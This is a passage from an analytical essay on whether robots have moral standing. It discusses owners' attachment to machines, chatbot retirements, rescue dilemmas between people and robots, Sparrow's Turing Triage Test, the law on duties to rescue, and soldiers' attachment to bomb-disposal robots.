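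Bryson (2015) later argued in *clones should not be slaves* that people will own whatever they manufacture and that nobody should own a being with moral standing, so nobody should manufacture one. She reached the same conclusion in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, writing that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to".

Backups protect the owner from losing the robot's memories, but a robot that could feel pain would still feel it even if it had been backed up. Bryson's proposal therefore depends mainly on building robots that cannot suffer. Backing up such robots would only be a convenience for their owners.

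Her proposal also cannot stop owners from valuing a particular machine. The Roomba already met much of her specification. It was a mass-produced disc with no face, it communicated in beeps, and the company would exchange a broken one. Spot's owners still had reservations about sending it back. People feel the same about a grandfather's watch or a child's first teddy bear, and no manufacturer can prevent this by making the next one identical, because the shared history is with the original.

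Bryson could rightly answer that this attachment creates no obligation to the robot, so Spot's owners did not wrong Spot. But her rule about spending leaves open whether an owner's affection counts as part of a robot's utility. If it does, Aya may spend far more on HK-12 than its housework is worth. If it doesn't, the rule would also forbid paying to restore the watch, which seems too strict. The sensible reading is that affection counts, as long as the owner knows she is spending the money for her own sake or her children's, not the robot's.

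### New software in the same product

A company can also replace what an owner cares about in a robot by changing only its software. The best-documented cases involve chatbots and companion apps, which are not robots. They have no body to repair, and their users never owned the underlying model.

In 2023 the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play features. Many users reacted as though their companion had died, according to research summarised in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). OpenAI met similar opposition when it removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It restored GPT-4o after the protests, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

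Lai analysed 1,482 posts from nine days of the first protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13 per cent described practical dependence, such as work built around the model. The posts came from only 381 accounts and all used the protest's hashtag, so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT users in general. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, examined 61,846 posts over eight months and concluded that users do not necessarily see a newer version as a replacement for an older one.

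Users can be wrong about what has changed. Many called GPT-4o's successors "cold" or "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) set out to test that complaint and, as its title indicates, disputes it. The users' distress was real either way, but a company that wanted to help them would need to know whether they missed something the old model did or the old model itself.

A robot, too, can become a different companion while its body stays the same. If an update altered how HK-12 spoke to the children, the family might feel that they had lost it even though it was still in their kitchen. Lai also found that users protested partly because they had no choice, which suggests that a robot's owner would object less to an update she could refuse or reverse. The reaction may be weaker for robots, because conversation is nearly everything a chatbot offers, whereas a vacuum cleaner still cleans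 the floor after an update changes its beeps.

The shutdown of the Soulmate app is a closer parallel to moving a robot's memory. Lai reports that some users tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service, while others felt that it belonged to that one app and grieved for it as irrevocably dead. An offer to transfer a robot's memory could therefore satisfy some owners but be useless to others.

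### A repair at 900 or a new robot at 1,000

Suppose a technician offers to repair Aya's HK-12 for €900 and expects it to last another three years. A new robot costs €1,000 and should last five.

| | Repair HK-12 | Buy a new robot |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €900 | €1,000 |
| Expected years of use | 3 | 5 |
| Cost per year | €300 | €200 |

Repairing HK-12 costs €100 more per year of use than replacing it, or €300 more over three years, even though the repair is cheaper upfront. The yearly costs would be equal if the technician charged €600 or if the repair lasted four and a half years.

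The comparison assumes that Aya will want a robot for the full five years. If she needs one for only three, perhaps because the children will be old enough to do their own washing, she should compare the prices directly. The repair then saves her €100, unless she could later sell the new robot for more than that. The estimate that HK-12 will last three years could also be wrong. If it fails after two, the repair will have cost €450 a year, compared with €200 a year for the new robot.

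Paying the extra €300 can be reasonable. It comes to about €8 a month, and people spend more than that on things they care about less. The children may be attached to HK-12, or Aya may not want to learn new controls. She can justify the expense without believing that the robot has feelings, just as people can justify repairing a watch.

Aya can make the choice clearer by asking what she is paying to keep. Suppose the manufacturer will copy HK-12's memory into the new robot for €150. The new robot then costs €1,150, or €230 a year, and keeping the old one costs only €210 more over three years. But she would now be paying that €210 just to keep the original body. If she would not pay it, she valued the memory and should take the copy.

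Aya would be making a mistake if she paid for the repair because she thought buying another robot would hurt HK-12, since she has no evidence that it can be hurt. The repair would also be a mistake if she had stopped noticing how badly the robot cleans, as the students stopped taking account of their cars' faults. Before she hears the quote, she could guard against this by writing down what the robot does badly and the most she would pay. A care home manager has a further reason to be careful, because the €300 would come out of the residents' budget. The manager could justify spending it by the residents' attachment to the robot, but not by his or her own.

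These sums don't apply if HK-12 is dangerous. If the technician cannot promise that its arms will stay under control, keeping it in use might injure a child, which matters more than the extra €300 cost, so Aya should buy the new robot. If the children cannot bear to part with HK-12, she can have the technician remove its battery and let it stand in the hall.

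## Saving a person or a robot in an emergency

Suppose a fire breaks out in Aya's house while HK-12 is in the hall and her neighbour Ben is asleep on the sofa. A passer-by has time to drag out only one. Almost anyone would say the passer-by should save Ben. He can suffer and has a life to lose, whereas nobody has good evidence that HK-12 feels anything. According to Mamak, current legal systems also put human life above everything else they protect.

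She could still leave Ben behind. In thick smoke she might mistake a humanlike robot for a person and pull out whichever she reached first. Or she might know that HK-12 is a robot and hesitate anyway, because Aya's children are screaming its name from the pavement or because she thinks it is frightened. Better design could prevent the mistake, but the hesitation is harder to deal with, and psychologists have tried to find out what causes it.

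### Sparing a robot that seems to feel

In *Saving the Robot or the Human?* (2019), Sari Nijssen of Radboud University and her colleagues asked adults to imagine a group of injured people whom they could save only by sacrificing one individual who would otherwise be unharmed. This individual was a human, a humanlike robot or a robot that was obviously a machine. The researchers introduced the robots with either a neutral story or one that gave them human qualities.

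According to *Caring About Robots* (2019), a blog post about the research, participants were more willing to sacrifice robots than humans, but some would not sacrifice even a robot. Participants were more reluctant when the robot looked human or the story had given it human qualities. In a second experiment, stories about a robot's feelings made participants more reluctant to sacrifice it than stories about its ability to act on its own initiative did. This agrees with Gray and colleagues' results on perceived experience.

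*Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019), an announcement from LMU, the Munich university where one of the researchers works, reports that "many" participants were ready to let others die for a robot once they had heard about its supposed emotions. It gives no percentage, so "many" could mean a tenth of them or most. The direction of the effect is clear enough, but a fire service could not use the announcement to estimate how many rescuers would hesitate.

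People can also become less willing to sacrifice a robot while still valuing it less than a human. In an invented example, 95 per cent of participants would sacrifice a plain machine, 80 per cent a robot described as having feelings, and 40 per cent a human. The description would reduce willingness to sacrifice the robot by 15 percentage points, but twice as many participants would still sacrifice it as would sacrifice a human.

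The dilemma makes the answers harder to interpret, because participants had to harm someone who was safe. *Caring About Robots* compares it to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people say they would pull a lever to send it towards one person instead, but far fewer would push a large man into its path. Those who refuse object to killing him, and don't think his life is worth more than the other five. Participants who spared the robot may also have objected to killing it, without comparing the value of its life with the lives of the group. The passer-by at Aya's house has no such reason to spare HK-12, since the fire threatens both it and Ben. An experiment on how much people value robots would do better to put one robot and one person in equal danger and let participants save one.

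According to *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), Radboud's announcement of the study, participants were less likely to sacrifice the robot when the researchers presented it as a conscious being with its own thoughts, pain and emotions. Anyone who believed that description had good reason to hesitate. Their answers don't show that people would do the same for a robot that nobody had described this way, although a manufacturer could easily put a similar story in an advertisement. The injured people were anonymous, so researchers would have to give them stories too in order to separate the effect of feelings from the effect of knowing more about one of the victims.

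People can feel concern for a robot and still feel more for a person. Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* describes an experiment in which 14 people lay in a brain scanner and watched videos of a human or a robot receiving affection or abuse. Their responses to the affection were similar, but the human's apparent abuse caused more concern than the robot's. The sample was very small, and the experiment did not involve a rescue.

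### Choosing between robots

Other experiments show which robots people would protect, but not whether they would do so at a human's expense. *The effect of conversation on altruism* (Maalouly, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Riek and colleagues (2009) showed 120 people online a film clip of either a boy or one of four robots. The robots ranged from a Roomba-like robot to a humanlike android, and in some clips people treated the character cruelly. The researchers then asked viewers which of the four robots they would save in an earthquake. Viewers felt more empathy for the humanlike robots and said they would take greater risks to save them.

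People's willingness to take risks for robots is worrying even when no other person needs rescuing. Someone who runs back into a burning house for a robot endangers herself and any firefighter who has to go in after her. People already do this for pets, but pets, unlike robots, are known to be capable of suffering.

In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 people videos of someone physically mistreating a spider-like, a two-legged or a humanoid robot. They too found that how human the robot looked determined whether viewers gave it moral consideration, while viewers' own moral values affected the reasons they gave. If this also applies in emergencies, lecturing people about ethics might change how they justify a rescue more than whom they rescue.

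A robot's purpose can also matter. Wang and Krumhuber (2018), in *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*, gave 151 people in London written descriptions of robots. Some worked in shops, for example as sales staff, while others kept lonely people company. Participants rated the social robots' capacity for emotion at 25.9 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the commercial robots' at 13.5. They rated the two kinds as almost equally capable of thinking. In a later experiment, 110 people had to decide which of four robots to expose to a shock. They were more likely to protect robots of high social value, and this tendency was linked to how much emotion they perceived in the robots.

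A rescuer might therefore hesitate longer over a care home's companion robot than over a warehouse robot of the same shape. But even the social robots scored only about a quarter of the maximum for emotion. Some participants may also have protected them for the sake of the lonely people who would miss them. That is a good reason for choosing one robot over another, but nobody in this experiment had to choose between a robot and a person.

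The children in the most recent study did not either. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, showed five- and six-year-olds in Changsha, China, pictures of a vehicle heading towards one or more characters. The children could press a switch to send it down another road, where it would hit somebody else. The characters in each picture were either all human or all robots. In one experiment, with 36 children, the characters had kept or broken everyday rules, such as waiting in line. In the other, with 38 children, the characters had protected or hurt people.

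The children cared mainly about how the characters had behaved. When a well-behaved character was in the vehicle's path, they diverted it at least 97 per cent of the time, whether the character was a human or a robot. They thought it more appropriate to save a human who had hurt people than a robot that had done so (p = .006), but made no such distinction between well-behaved humans and robots. They also seemed to divert the vehicle more often for harmful humans than for harmful robots, though this difference disappeared under another statistical model.

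Zeng and colleagues suggest that children may grant even badly behaved humans a basic level of moral consideration, whereas a robot's protection depends more on its good behaviour. Ladak and colleagues likewise found that adults gave most weight to whether an artificial being acted on moral judgments. However, Zeng and colleagues did not ask the children whether they thought robots feel pain or are easier to mend than people, and either belief could explain the difference.

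The children may also have pressed the switch whenever they saw somebody good in front of the vehicle, with little thought for who was on the other road. In some pictures one well-behaved human stood on each road, so diverting the vehicle killed one instead of the other, yet the children still diverted it 98 or 99 per cent of the time. If they were responding this way, we can learn little from their answers about how they would choose between a robot and a person.

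It is unclear whether children are more protective of robots than adults are. Reinecke and colleagues found that children were much more likely than adults to think a robot could be hurt. In her doctoral research, Nijssen studied, among other things, whether people would rescue a robot from a collision. *Adults, not children, prefer friendly looking robots* (2021) reports that she found adults and children equally inclined to treat robots as humans.

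### From a questionnaire to a fire

A participant who says she would let three strangers die to save a robot faces no consequences for her answer. She doesn't hear the strangers or meet their families. The children in Changsha had unlimited time to press the switch, while a driver may have only a second or two. In a real fire, most people would probably go towards a human voice before thinking about the robot.

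A real emergency could also make people more protective of a robot. HK-12's face and the children's screams might affect the passer-by more than a paragraph about a robot's inner life would. The story in the hammer experiment that Wieringa and colleagues cite made people hesitate to hit a real machine. But *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) reports that how researchers framed a robot and how it behaved influenced how much mind people perceived in it in virtual environments, but not in real ones. The stories in Nijssen's experiments may therefore have affected people more than they would have with a real robot present.

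Researchers can't put people in mortal danger to find out how many volunteers would help. They could stage an emergency in virtual reality, but stories about robots may have the most influence there. A safer alternative would be a realistic drill in which an actor calls for help, a robot is in the way, and researchers time how long volunteers take to reach the actor. Until somebody does this, the experiments are better evidence of what makes people hesitate than of how many would fail to act.

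Delay matters even if everyone eventually makes the right choice. If a rescuer looks at HK-12 for five seconds before she turns to Ben, a questionnaire would still record that she saves the human, but Ben might not survive those five seconds.

### Sparrow's Turing Triage Test

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks an emergency could help us decide when a machine has moral standing equal to ours. In *The Turing Triage Test*, he imagines a senior medical officer at a hospital that has lost most of its electricity. She has two patients on life support and only enough power for one, so she has to let the other die. The decision may haunt her for years.

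Then the battery that runs the hospital's diagnostic AI begins to fail, and the AI starts using power that the surviving patient needs. If she switches the AI off, its circuits will fuse and it will never work again, but if she leaves it on, the patient will die. The AI converses as well as any human being, and it begs her to let it go on existing. Sparrow stipulates that no other lives depend on her choice.

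On Sparrow's account, machines will have the moral status of persons when choosing between a machine and a patient is roughly as difficult a dilemma as choosing between two patients. There must be good grounds for choosing either way, so that it would sometimes be legitimate to save the machine and let the patient die. It isn't enough for the officer to feel a pang as she switches the AI off. A dog would fail this demanding standard, although most people think a dog has some moral standing, so a machine that failed it might still matter for its own sake.

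Sparrow first considers the view that a person is a being with certain capacities, such as self-consciousness, reasoning and long-term projects. If engineers could build a machine that matched us in these capacities, they could presumably build one that far exceeded us. Before long, on this view, the officer would always be obliged to save the machine. Sparrow thinks this conclusion is so hard to accept that it counts against the view.

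But the conclusion follows only if having more of these capacities always gives a being a stronger claim. We don't usually think this about people; a doctor with one ventilator doesn't choose between two patients by their intelligence. If everyone above some threshold counts equally, a machine with extraordinary abilities would have the same claim as the patient, and the officer would face a dilemma. Some people would find even that hard to believe, but it is much easier to accept than a duty always to save the machine.

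Sparrow prefers a different account of persons, which he takes largely from the philosopher Raimond Gaita. On this account, our concept of a person depends on responses such as remorse, grief and sympathy. If the officer saw the dead patient's face in her dreams, we would understand why. Sparrow argues that nobody could seriously feel such remorse towards a machine, because we can't seriously believe that a machine has an inner life.

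To explain why, Sparrow imagines a machine that looks like a filing cabinet covered in flashing lights. Its engineer tells us which patterns mean pain and which mean happiness, and we treat it accordingly. Then she tells us she has been reading the wrong manual. Sparrow thinks we would now start to doubt whether the machine feels anything, and that nothing in its behaviour or structure could settle the matter. We have no such doubt about a person who burns her hand, because we simply see that she is in pain. He argues that a lifelike face wouldn't remove the doubt about the machine, since we would know that somebody had designed it.

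Sparrow anticipates the objection that people already grieve for machines, as some Roomba owners did. He says people who call a laptop "temperamental" are using a figure of speech, because if they really believed it had feelings, they would think everyone else callous for ignoring those feelings. This argument is convincing for laptops but less so for the participants in Nijssen's study who said they would let injured people die to spare a robot, unless they did not mean what they said.

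The story of the wrong manual also shows only that we can misread a machine, which is less than Sparrow needs. If a biologist misread an octopus's changes of colour for years, we would not conclude that the octopus felt nothing. If the filing cabinet were in pain, our failure to feel remorse would be evidence only about us. People have often felt no remorse for harming others they had learned to despise. Sparrow could answer that he means the responses that are appropriate, whatever people happen to feel. But then he has to explain why remorse is appropriate towards a patient and not towards a machine, which is hard to do without mentioning what each can feel.

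Danaher accepts behaviour as evidence of moral standing, so he would reach almost the opposite conclusion about the hospital case and count the AI's pleading in its favour. Neither philosopher gives the officer a way to check whether the pleading is sincere.

Even so, the hospital case is a good test of whether people mean what they say about robots. In *Can machines be people*, Sparrow argues that we should consider what it would be like to assert such claims seriously in everyday life. Telling Ben's parents that the passer-by had time to save him but chose HK-12 would be much harder than agreeing on a questionnaire that robots deserve moral consideration.

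### What each ground of standing implies

Mamak considers whom we should save under each of the main accounts of what could give a robot moral standing. The answer is least settled if standing depends on a robot's own properties. A robot with the intelligence of an insect would rank below a human. But if a robot had much the same morally important qualities as a human, Mamak thinks preferring the human would be discrimination based on what the robot is made of. The passer-by would then have to choose on some other basis, such as which one she could reach more easily.

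Mamak says robots might even deserve priority if they surpassed us in those qualities. He cites Sparrow as a defender of this position, but Sparrow presents it as a reason to reject the account of persons that implies it.

The Kantian argument from indirect duties gives the clearest reason to save the human, which is that we owe the robot itself nothing. A rescuer might fear that abandoning HK-12 would harden her character, but on this view her character matters because it affects how she treats people, so that fear could not justify leaving Ben to burn.

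If moral standing depends on our relations with robots, as Coeckelbergh and Gunkel propose, it is much less clear whom to save first. Mamak thinks humans would probably come first, because the relations originate with them. But he reports that Coeckelbergh has since suggested that the approach is human-centred in how we come to know about others, and not necessarily in its morality. Aya's children are far closer to HK-12 than to a stranger in the house, and it would be appalling if the stranger counted for less as a result. A defender of the relational view would have to say that relations among human beings in general protect the stranger, even if nobody present knows him.

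Environmental ethics is similarly divided. Human-centred versions favour the person, while versions that value whole ecosystems leave the question open. Mamak gives the example of a gorilla that a worker at Cincinnati Zoo killed in 2016 to protect a three-year-old boy who had fallen into its enclosure. Some environmental ethicists were unsure whether this was right. On such a view, Mamak says, we might sacrifice a human if destroying something else would irreparably damage nature. Losing a mass-produced household robot seems unlikely to do that, so even this view gives the passer-by little reason to leave Ben behind.

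### When sparing the robot is a crime

The passer-by has to obey existing law, whatever philosophers decide. Mamak uses the example of Poland, where Article 162 of the criminal code makes it a crime to fail to help someone in immediate danger of death or grievous bodily harm, punishable by up to three years in prison. The duty covers only human beings, so someone who watches an animal drown may be behaving badly but does not commit this crime.

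The law excuses a bystander from helping if doing so would put her or another person in danger of death or serious injury, but not if it would endanger only property. Mamak imagines a person on fire and a witness whose expensive coat is the only thing that could smother the flames. The witness must use the coat even though it will be ruined. By the same reasoning, a bystander must sacrifice a robot if that is necessary to save someone, and letting the person die instead could be a crime.

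The passer-by at Aya's house might also escape punishment because Polish law lets her stay outside if the fire makes it dangerous to go in. She also doesn't commit the crime if the fire brigade can help promptly. Mamak's argument applies most clearly when a rescue is safe for the rescuer but would harm the robot, for example when she could stop a runaway cart by pushing HK-12 in front of it.

Mamak applies the argument to Nijssen's dilemmas and concludes that anyone who hesitated to sacrifice the robot in real life would be committing a crime. This goes too far, because the Polish provision punishes people who do not help, and someone who hesitates for a moment and then pushes the robot in front of the cart has helped. He is right about people who would refuse to sacrifice the robot at all.

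The rescuer's beliefs also matter. A witness commits no crime if she doesn't realise that a man lying on a park bench is having a heart attack. Similarly, if she mistakes a lifelike robot for a human and saves it while a real human dies, she lacks the intent that the crime requires. Mamak thinks this exposes a practical problem with Danaher's view. If we treated every robot that behaved like a human as a human, there might be nobody to punish, and the law would still have failed to protect the person who died.

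Many countries with legal systems based on English common law would treat the passer-by differently. England and most American states impose no general duty to rescue a stranger, so someone who carried out HK-12 and left Ben inside would usually have committed no crime. A duty can still arise from a person's role or earlier actions. Parents must help their children, a lifeguard must help swimmers, and someone who started the fire may have to help the people inside.

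Even where the law imposes no duty to rescue, people may not kill someone to save a robot. If a driver deliberately swerves into a pedestrian to avoid hitting a robot and the pedestrian dies, a prosecutor can charge the driver with the killing. The European Convention on Human Rights does not allow people to use lethal force to protect a robot. Mamak points out that it allows such force in only a few situations, such as when it is absolutely necessary to defend a person from unlawful violence.

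### Making robots easy to tell from people

Mamak recommends designing humanlike robots so that people can tell at a glance, and from a distance, that they are robots. A manufacturer could add a light, or an object that sticks out of the robot's head. He would accept limiting this rule to places where a mistake could endanger people, such as roads, and he would exempt sex robots because people use them almost entirely in private.

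He also wants robots to identify themselves electronically to other machines, especially self-driving cars. A car that recognises people by their shape might otherwise swerve to avoid a robot and hit a human. Temperature sensors could help the car tell the difference, and Mamak suggests developers not train such systems to recognise humans by appearance alone.

Mamak accepts that Bryson's advice against humanlike bodies could work in theory, but he thinks the desire to build robots in our own image is too strong for a ban to succeed. He also thinks humanlike robots are useful, for example as companions.

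A visible mark should help cars tell robots from people, but a car could also mistake a person for a robot if they carry something similar. A cyclist may wear a light on her helmet, and a prankster could attach a robot's transmitter to a child's coat. Hitting a person because of such a mistake is far worse than sparing a robot by mistake. Carmakers should therefore program cars to treat anything human-shaped as human unless there is strong evidence to the contrary, which must be more than one radio signal.

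The mark would do less to counter sympathy, because the participants who spared a robot in Nijssen's experiments already knew it was a robot, and would have learned nothing new from a light on its head. LMU quotes Markus Paulus, one of her co-authors, as saying that attempts to humanise robots "should not go too far", because they could conflict with the robots' purpose of helping us. Robots that work around people in danger should therefore probably express less emotion, as well as carry a clear mark. Mamak accepts that his recommendations won't solve every problem, but says society should tell people plainly to sacrifice robots to save humans, however cute the robots are.

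### A 5 per cent chance of saving a life

Suppose part of the ceiling has come down on Ben and a beam is slipping towards his chest. A firefighter could prop up the beam with a robot, which would be crushed. She estimates that Ben would then have a 5 per cent chance of surviving. Without the prop, he will die. Assume, for the sake of argument, that the robot has a tenth of the moral standing of a person.

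Using the robot gives Ben a 5 per cent chance of survival, which saves 0.05 of a life on average, but she would lose a robot worth 0.1 of a life. Under a weighted rule, she therefore spares the robot and lets Ben die. Under a rule of absolute human priority, she gives up the robot for any real chance of saving him. The table shows how the two rules compare when the numbers change.

| What the firefighter could do | Lives saved on average | Value of the robots lost | Weighted rule | Absolute human priority |
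|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use one robot for a 5 per cent chance of saving one person | 0.05 | 0.1 | Spare the robot | Use the robot |
| Use one robot for a 20 per cent chance of saving one person | 0.2 | 0.1 | Use the robot | Use the robot |
| Use one robot for a 5 per cent chance of saving three people | 0.15 | 0.1 | Use the robot | Use the robot |
| Use eleven robots to save one person for certain | 1.0 | 1.1 | Spare the robots | Use the robots |

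The weighted rule gives real weight to the robot's standing. Under absolute priority, the firefighter would have to destroy a thousand robots for a one-in-a-million chance of saving Ben. If each robot matters for its own sake, that seems wrong. Few people would have a dog killed to give a stranger such a tiny chance, and they don't think refusing insults the stranger. We also let people drive, although we know some drivers will kill someone, so we don't give human life absolute priority.

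But in the last row of the table, the weighted rule requires the firefighter to let Ben die, even though she could certainly save him, because eleven robots together are worth more than he is. Manufacturers can make robots by the thousand, so enough of them could outweigh any number of people. Someone might accept this about beings that truly have a tenth of our moral standing. Most people would probably conclude that small claims should not add up in this way, or that a weight of 0.1 is too high.

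Absolute priority is also far easier to follow. The firefighter has seconds to act, and nobody can tell her whether a robot counts for 0.1 or 0.01, a difference that would reverse the answer in the first row. The 5 per cent is a guess too, and if she is fond of the robot she may guess too low without realising it. A company could also exploit a weighted rule by making its robots whimper so that people rate them more highly. Under absolute priority, a trapped person can at least count on the firefighter not to stop and compare him with a machine.

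One compromise is to put humans first whenever the chance of saving them is more than slight, say above 1 per cent, and to weigh the human against the robot when the chance is lower. The firefighter would then use the robot to help Ben, but she would not have to destroy a thousand robots for a one-in-a-million chance of saving someone. The 1 per cent figure is arbitrary, but a fire service could choose a threshold in advance, when it has time to think, and leave the firefighter to judge only whether Ben has a realistic chance.

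The 0.1 could also represent doubt. The calculation would be the same if the firefighter thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the robot had the same standing as a person and a 90 per cent chance that it had none. But the 0.1 must not stand for how much people love the robot. Aya's children would grieve if HK-12 were destroyed, and their grief would be a real harm, but a much smaller one than Ben's death.

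Nobody has given a good reason to think that HK-12 counts for a tenth of a person. If its weight is zero, the two rules agree, and the firefighter should push it under the beam. She would be destroying a €1,000 household robot to give Ben a 5 per cent chance of living.

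## Sending robots into danger in place of people

The firefighter beside Ben has seconds to choose, but an army, a police force or the operator of a nuclear plant can decide months ahead which jobs go to a robot, how many robots it is prepared to lose, and who may call one back. Planners have time to calculate the risks, but they also make the same decision hundreds of times. A slight reluctance to risk the robot, which would rarely matter in a single fire, could eventually lead to someone's death.

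### Which jobs go to the robot

Bomb disposal is the clearest case. With a robot, a technician who would otherwise walk up to the device in a padded suit can stay at a distance, watch through the robot's cameras and use its arm to pull the device apart. According to P. W. Singer's *Excerpt from the Book*, US forces had no ground robots when they went into Iraq in 2003 and 2,400 by the end of 2005. Trevino (2007), in *Saving Robots to Save Battlefield Lives*, reports that the original requirement was for 162 robots and that the number later passed 4,000. The officer who managed the Baghdad repair shop told him that you can replace a robot but not a human.

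Knight Ridder's *In Afghanistan, Iraq, robots save American lives* quotes an army official who wanted robots to take over many "dull, dirty and dangerous" tasks. But sending a robot doesn't remove all the danger, because someone may have to retrieve it. In *The Quiet Professional* (Carpenter, 2013), technicians said they had to walk out and fetch robots that lost radio contact, spun in circles for no obvious reason or became tangled in the tube used to set off a charge. Planners should therefore estimate how often a person will have to go out after the robot.

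In combat, the enemy may set out to destroy the robot. A marine officer told Trevino that insurgents in Iraq shot at bomb disposal robots because they knew how effective the machines were. How many robots a unit can accept losing then depends largely on how quickly new ones arrive. Ukrainian units now use ground robots to carry supplies forward and wounded soldiers back, and sometimes to attack. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots, though this claim comes from one side in the war.

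Police forces also send robots ahead of officers. In March 2024 Massachusetts State Police sent Roscoe, a four-legged robot, into a house where an armed man had barricaded himself, and the man shot it. The bullets might otherwise have hit an officer or a police dog. In 2016 Dallas police instead used a robot to carry the explosive that killed a gunman who had murdered five officers. This kept other officers out of his range, but the police still had to justify killing him, and they could not do so by pointing out that the robot was expendable.

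Industrial planners usually have more time than a commander dealing with a bomb beside a busy road, who often can't wait. In 2017, the company that runs the wrecked Fukushima nuclear plant abandoned a robot that got stuck inside one of the reactors, and could wait for engineers to build a better one.

Whatever the setting, someone has to be responsible for the decision to send a robot into danger. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), military personnel expected robots to become very capable, but still wanted them to play a supporting role and people to remain responsible. They also said soldiers would follow a robot's advice only if they deeply trusted its technical functioning.

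### How bomb technicians feel about their robots

Carpenter interviewed 23 US military bomb disposal personnel. All of them defined a robot as a tool, a machine or a mechanical system, but many gave theirs a name and a sex. One operator called his robot Elly and coaxed it with endearments while it took explosives apart. Another team often slept in its truck with the robot in the centre aisle, and the youngest member named it Danielle so he would have a woman to cuddle at night.

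The names were often jokes, and losing a robot was far less serious than losing a colleague, but it still affected people. A navy technician whom Carpenter calls Jed remembered feeling angry that somebody had blown up his robot, a little melancholy, and glad that the bomb had destroyed it instead of him. Losing the robot also brought him "one step closer" to having to get out of the truck himself. Wade, an army technician, kept his robot Fido clean and charged because he knew that if anything happened to it, he would have to do the next job himself.

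A technician can look after a robot very carefully without thinking he could wrong it. He depends on it to stay alive himself, and he may simply be grateful that it works. Several technicians also saw the robot as an extension of their own hands or personality, which would give them a reason to mind losing it even if it had no moral standing. But one soldier said that if his team felt anything towards its robot, it was mostly anger and frustration.

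Journalists and manufacturers tell more dramatic stories. Armed Forces Journal's *Robots on the battlefield* (2007) mentions soldiers who gave their robots honorary promotions and Purple Hearts, the medal for American troops wounded or killed in action. Joel Garreau told the best-known story in the Washington Post in 2007. A roboticist had built a many-legged machine to clear mines by stepping on them. It lost a leg with each explosion and crawled on with the rest, until the colonel in charge stopped the test, calling it inhumane.

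The robot was doing what its designer intended. The colonel could feel sorry for it because this was only a test. In a real minefield, there would still have been mines ahead of the robot, and his own soldiers might have been the next to cross.

The same caution applies to the story of Scooby Doo, a bomb disposal robot made by iRobot. NZ Herald (2006) reports that, after an explosion destroyed it, a soldier told the repair technicians, "Please fix Scooby Doo because he saved my life." The story comes from iRobot's chief executive, who had an obvious interest in telling it. He credited the robot with 35 successful missions, but Northshore Magazine counted 19 tally marks on its casing, for 17 improvised bombs, a car bomb and an unexploded bomb. Both figures could be right if there was nothing to mark after some missions.

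The army's repair system could not always satisfy such a request. The Baghdad workshop aimed to finish each repair within four hours so that no unit had to work without a robot. According to the U.S. Army's *Robot repair shop helps keep troops safe*, it met this target for well over 90 per cent of equipment and otherwise exchanged the damaged robot for another. Its manager told Trevino that his staff could build a robot from mixed parts as long as they had a serial plate. So a soldier might get back "his" robot with little of the original left except the plate.

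The four-hour rule is sensible because a unit that waits a week for its own robot may have to send technicians out on foot. If a soldier's request adds no delay, the workshop could reasonably grant it, both for his sake and because he already knows how that robot handles.

### Whether attachment changes the risks people take

Carpenter asked technicians whether danger to the robot had ever affected their decisions, and concluded from their answers that it had not. Brady, the operator who talked to Elly, answered "yes and no". He would always rather lose a robot than a person, but after using one for four months, he did not want to learn the quirks of another. He was thinking of a colleague in a bomb suit as the alternative, which makes the choice easy. It is harder to know what he would do if holding the robot back only made a job slower or slightly riskier.

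Interviews are a poor way to find out whether attachment to a robot makes people hesitate. A technician may not notice that he waited ten seconds longer before sending the robot into danger, and a professional who prides himself on cool judgment is unlikely to say that fondness for a robot affected it. Carpenter's sample was also small, and she says her findings indicate relationships, "not empirical certainties". She was still worried, and in *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield* (2013) she says that nobody wants an operator to hesitate because he sees the robot as more than a tool.

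A later experiment measured what people did, although only in a simulation. The University of South Australia (2019) describes research by Mark Billinghurst, James Wen and colleagues at the US Air Force Academy, in which teams carried out tasks with either a personified robot or an ordinary one. Teams with the personified robot were 12 per cent less likely to risk their robot's destruction. They worked harder to compensate, took more personal risks and achieved about as much overall as the other teams.

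This is the most direct evidence that attachment can shift danger from a robot to people. The university's announcement omits the number of participants and the uncertainty in the 12 per cent figure. The personal risks were also imaginary, so a player who exposes her character to gunfire to save a likeable robot loses nothing and may enjoy the game more. The researchers created the attachment by personifying the robot, whereas Fido's owner became attached to his by depending on it. Nobody seems to have measured whether real technicians take more risks for a robot they have named.

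Mamak and Kowalczewska (2023), in *Military robots should not look like a humans*, think armies should avoid humanlike designs. Armies use robots to reduce the number of people killed, and a humanlike body could defeat that purpose. Soldiers might mistake the robot for a person in the confusion of battle, or become so attached to it that they risk their own lives to save it or hesitate to sacrifice it. No humanlike robots were on the battlefield when they wrote.

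Their advice would help, but it can't prevent attachment completely. Carpenter's technicians named robots that were remote-controlled machines with cameras and an arm. Working with a robot every day and owing it their safety seems to be enough for people to become attached to it.

Planners can also decide in advance who may call a robot back and why. US bomb disposal teams already discuss a job as it unfolds, and the team leader makes the final decision. An operator who wants to withdraw the robot should have to give a reason aloud. Good reasons include having no spare when there are two more devices on the road, or a cable that is about to snag, since somebody would have to go and free it. If the only reason is that the operator feels the robot has been through enough, the team leader should send it on.

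### Thinking less of a robot because the work will destroy it

People may also care less about a robot once they know that its job will destroy it. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) tested this in the last of the six studies in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*. They asked participants to imagine robots physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans, and showed them a computer-generated video of one introducing itself. A control group learned nothing more. A second group read that the robots wear out and eventually die. A third read that the robots work in places too hazardous for humans, such as radioactive mines, where radiation damage inevitably kills them early.

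The 519 participants who passed a comprehension check then rated, from 0 to 100, whether such a robot could understand that it was being harmed and whether it would be wrong to harm it, exploit it or let it die.

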